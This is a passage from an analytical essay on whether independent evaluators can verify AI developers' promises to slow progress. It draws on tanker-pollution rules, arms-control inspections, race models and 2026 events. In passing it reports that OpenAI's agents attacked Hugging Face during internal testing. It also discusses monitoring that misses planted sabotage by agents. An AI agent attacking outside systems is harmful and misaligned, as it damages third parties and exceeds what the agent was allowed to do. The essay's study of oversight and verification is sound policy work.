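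One kind of rule limited how much oil a tanker could discharge. Away from coasts and protected areas, it could release at most 60 litres per mile and 1/15,000 of its capacity per voyage. Under the voyage limit, the average tanker would release about 7 tons instead of 400. To enforce the per-mile limit, an aircraft or naval vessel had to catch the ship exceeding it, and then only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute. Inspectors in oil-exporting ports could enforce the voyage limit more easily, since a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped too much.

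The other kind required equipment, such as separate ballast tanks that kept seawater from mixing with the oil. Inspectors could check for the equipment in any port, and a government could detain a ship that lacked it.

Oil companies preferred the discharge limits to the equipment rule, which required separate ballast tanks. The tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, whereas careful handling could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Yet *Regime Design Matters* (1994), also by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, found much higher compliance with the equipment rule. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same years, and owners had strong financial reasons to break both, so Mitchell attributes the difference to the design of the rules.

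Besides visibility, Mitchell credits the credible penalties, the use of existing inspection systems, and equipment that prevented violations rather than merely deterring them. The comparison therefore can't show how well visibility would have worked alone, much as the Gujarat experiment couldn't separate the effects of random assignment and back-checks.

A promise to slow the pace of AI progress resembles the discharge limit, because someone has to measure a quantity that varies and that the developer would like to understate. A promise to install no more than a certain number of chips in a building, or to start no large training run without tamper-proof logs, is closer to the equipment rule, because an evaluator could check it on any day. However, separate ballast tanks also leave a tanker with little dirty ballast water to dump, whereas excellent logs don't prevent a developer from racing.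 A rule should therefore be easy to check and also make the unwanted conduct difficult.

### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states seldom give inspectors unrestricted access, even though doing so could remove the fear of cheating. An inspector who confirms that a military base has no banned weapons also learns where its defences are weak. A workable agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the other side would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

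In the example of the two developers, suppose that each ten-percentage-point increase in detection also reveals secrets worth 0.4 to a rival that breaks the agreement. Racing alone then pays 5 + 4*q*, and the detection rate has to reach 50%, not 25%, to deter cheating. If the secrets are worth 0.8 instead, better detection raises the gain from cheating as much as the expected punishment, so no amount of inspection is enough.

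Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had concealed the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspections could reveal how he was protected. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 invasion. An outsider could make the same mistake about a developer that refuses access because it fears leaks.

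Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or aircraft. Warships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because inspectors would have seen how few supplies it had. In the Cold War, spy satellites made the first limits on strategic missiles possible without inspections.

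Smaller, mobile missiles were harder to count. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty instead relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a Soviet factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. A secure enclave that releases a single agreed fact about a model follows the same principle.

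Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on cases that account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is significant. But they chose the cases for variety, so the cases can't show how often the trade-off prevents an agreement. They suggest that a third-party monitor could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether each side complied. Both sides would have to trust the monitor to report violations and to keep its records from their rivals, which is what developers already ask of METR.

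A large data centre is somewhat like a battleship in that it takes a long time to build and satellites can see its construction. But an observer can't easily tell from outside whether it is serving customers or training a new model. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that states want to restrain costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. A limit on new data centres would be much easier to check than a limit on training, but it would also restrict ordinary customers' use of AI.

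### The realist objection

The importance of American power and British weakness in these cases fits John Mearsheimer's argument, made in the mid-1990s, that institutions mostly reflect the interests of the strongest states and have little independent effect on what those states do. On this view, governments comply when they would have behaved much the same way anyway, so people credit an inspectorate with a peace it didn't create.

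The history of the tanker rules partly supports him. Shipping states accepted the equipment requirement largely to avert an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell, 1993) describes Britain, which led earlier efforts, as having only a mildly strong commitment to environmental protection and only moderate power. Pressure from a powerful state may well explain why the better rule existed.

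Realists also argue that states care about who gains more, not just whether they gain. Suppose each developer in the two-developer example judges an outcome by subtracting half of its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 1.5 a round, mutual racing is worth 0.5, and racing alone is still worth 5. The detection rate would have to be at least 87.5% for restraint to be the better choice. If each developer subtracts more than about 55% of its rival's payoff, no detection rate is high enough to sustain restraint.

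Keohane and Martin replied in 1995 that institutions can depend on power and interests and still affect what states do. Governments spend money and effort on institutions because they expect them to make a difference, which suggests that institutions have some effect. Concern about relative gains varies with the situation, and an institution can reduce it by showing how the gains are shared.

I find the reply more convincing as an account of the tankers than as a general promise about rivals.

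American pressure can explain why both rules existed. But both applied to the same countries at the same time, so power alone does not easily explain why owners obeyed one much more than the other.

Neither side of this debate thinks information can create a shared interest where there is none. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve, which makes meaningful arms control impossible. That is an advocate's reading of their aims, and the superpowers reached agreements during the Cold War despite deep hostility. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more modestly that both sides must be open to a deal before it is worth working out how to verify one.

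### When knowing a rival's strength adds to the danger

Keohane focused mainly on information about intentions and compliance. Information about capabilities can have a different effect. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI and found that the teams could be safer if they knew less about one another.

In their model, each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so it can move ahead by cutting precautions. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1,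 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *e* is 1 and both teams know that one leads by 0.3. To overtake the leader, the other team has to set its safety more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the other team would do this, because a chance of success just under 50% is better than losing. The leader can deter it only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so disaster becomes more likely as the lead narrows and is nearly certain when the teams are almost level.

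If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks and strong ones don't. The winner is then reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, even two strong teams can take large risks if they are close together. With two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 |
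|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 42% | 42% |

With full enmity and *μ* at 2, publishing both teams' capabilities raises the risk from 33% to 42%. With half the enmity and *μ* at 1, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information in some conditions and to keep it private in others. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

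Their model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption by adding a measure, *m*, of how decisive a small lead is. In a race between two states, a performance lead of 0.2 gives the leader about a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6, and 98% when it is 20.

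Public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In one example with strong enmity, the ranking reverses when *m* is about 6. Below that, cutting safety doesn't improve a state's chances enough to justify the risk, and states that discover a wide gap between them compete less. The safest case was the one in which states didn't even know their own capabilities, but no evaluator could bring that about.

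Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the country rushed to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. By contrast, the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed Americans that they were close behind in space, and they sped up. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues could have chosen others.

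In a variation that seems closer to AI, the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. A developer can cause harm without winning the race, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. If the two sides' precautions matter equally and *e* is 0.9, each side that doesn't know its own capability chooses a safety level only 55% as high as when only the winner's precautions matter, unless it would have chosen maximum safety. Each side's caution slows only that side, but its rival shares the benefit.

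These results don't justify secrecy by developers in general, because the models behind them include no agreement that an evaluator could help enforce. An evaluator can also report that a developer kept its promise without publishing how capable its AI systems are. This is harder if the promise concerns the pace of progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat confident expectations of rapid progress as a sign that states consider a race decisive. If so, the finding that Anthropic's research had roughly doubled in speed might encourage a close rival to cut corners and persuade a distant one to give up. A regulator could receive the exact figures while rivals saw only whether the developer had complied.

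### The 2026 calls to slow down

ETV Bharat reports that on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei urged the AI industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. He promised embedded evaluators as part of Anthropic's commitment to pacing, on the theory that each company would find it easier to slow down if somebody could check on the others.

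Nobody has yet made that commitment precise enough to check. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of verifying developers' safety claims, and she has the same worry about "pacing commitments". She thinks companies can and should slow down on their own when they need to, but that reducing the risk durably will probably take shared technical standards, enforced across the whole industry and internationally. Developers can't agree on such standards until they understand what each of them is doing now.

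An agreement could fail just because the pace of improvement is hard to measure. Suppose a pact lets each developer's models improve by 10 points a year on some index, a cheat's models improve by 20, and each measurement of the gain has a standard error of 3 points. After three months, an honest developer's models should have gained 2.5 points and a cheat's 5. If the evaluator sets its threshold so that it falsely accuses 10% of honest developers, it will catch only about 33% of cheats, short of the 45% the earlier example required.

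Waiting a year would raise the chance of detection to about 98%, but it would give the cheat a year's head start. If a developer values the next quarter at 80% of this one, it values the next year at only 41% of this one, so with the earlier payoffs, restraint would fail even if detection were certain. The evaluator needs a more precise measure, or a rule about something easier to observe, such as the computing power used in training. METR's estimates of acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions, so a sufficiently precise measure probably won't be available soon.

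An agreement between American companies would also leave out Chinese ones. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

A channel for reporting incidents may be a sensible first step because it requires much less than an agreement on the pace of AI development. A government can report an accident without opening its companies' data centres to a rival. But it can report only what it knows, and in the summer of 2026 developers took days or weeks to discover or disclose what their agents had done. Evaluators could help by telling their own government about incidents, even if the other country would never let those evaluators in. The channel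 would still have no practical effect if neither government used it.

### What anyone did differently

The strongest evidence that evaluators change what developers do is still that developers fixed flaws that government testers had found before release. Fixing a flaw protects a developer's customers and reputation, and the developer gives up little to do it, so this is the easiest case for Keohane's argument. A developer gives up much more by slowing down while a rival catches up.

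| Evaluator's finding | What followed | How strong the link is |
|---|---|---|
| Government testers found flaws before release | Developers dealt with the problems | Documented change |
| METR criticised the argument in Anthropic's February risk report | METR updated its review to anticipate changes to Anthropic's text | Documented, but a change to a document |
| METR explained why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI reported stronger safeguards | Unclear, since OpenAI also investigated the attack itself |
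| METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed | Anthropic promised its own analysis and new safety steps | Stated intention |

Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety, but she describes this as a response to the incidents. Axios reported OpenAI's pause on 18 August, eight days before METR and Redwood published their findings on the attack. The investigators had visited OpenAI three times by then and may have influenced the decision privately, but there is no public evidence that they did.

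Anthropic's response to the November assessment is a harder test, because acting on it could mean giving up a commercial lead. Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and said Anthropic's promised analysis would come with "new steps we're taking" on safety and security. He did not announce a slowdown. Since Anthropic's leaders already knew much of what METR reported, the findings gave them little new reason to behave differently. Any effect would have to come through rivals, customers or governments that learned something new from the assessment.

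Governments have acted on AI incidents, but California's lawsuit relied partly on OpenAI's own admissions, and METR's testimony to the Senate hasn't yet produced a law. No developer is known to have restrained itself because an evaluator confirmed that a rival was showing restraint. This is only weak evidence against Keohane's argument, because there was no precise agreement against which an evaluator could check developers' conduct.

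One remedy is to decide how to respond to a finding before anyone knows what it is. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a body of developers and evaluators whose roles would include coordinating responses to dangerous results. Two developers could start smaller by agreeing that if an evaluator finds that either one's monitoring misses more than a fixed share of planted sabotage, both will stop expanding their agents' permissions until that monitoring passes a second test. Each would publish the date it stopped, and the evaluator would check the permission records.
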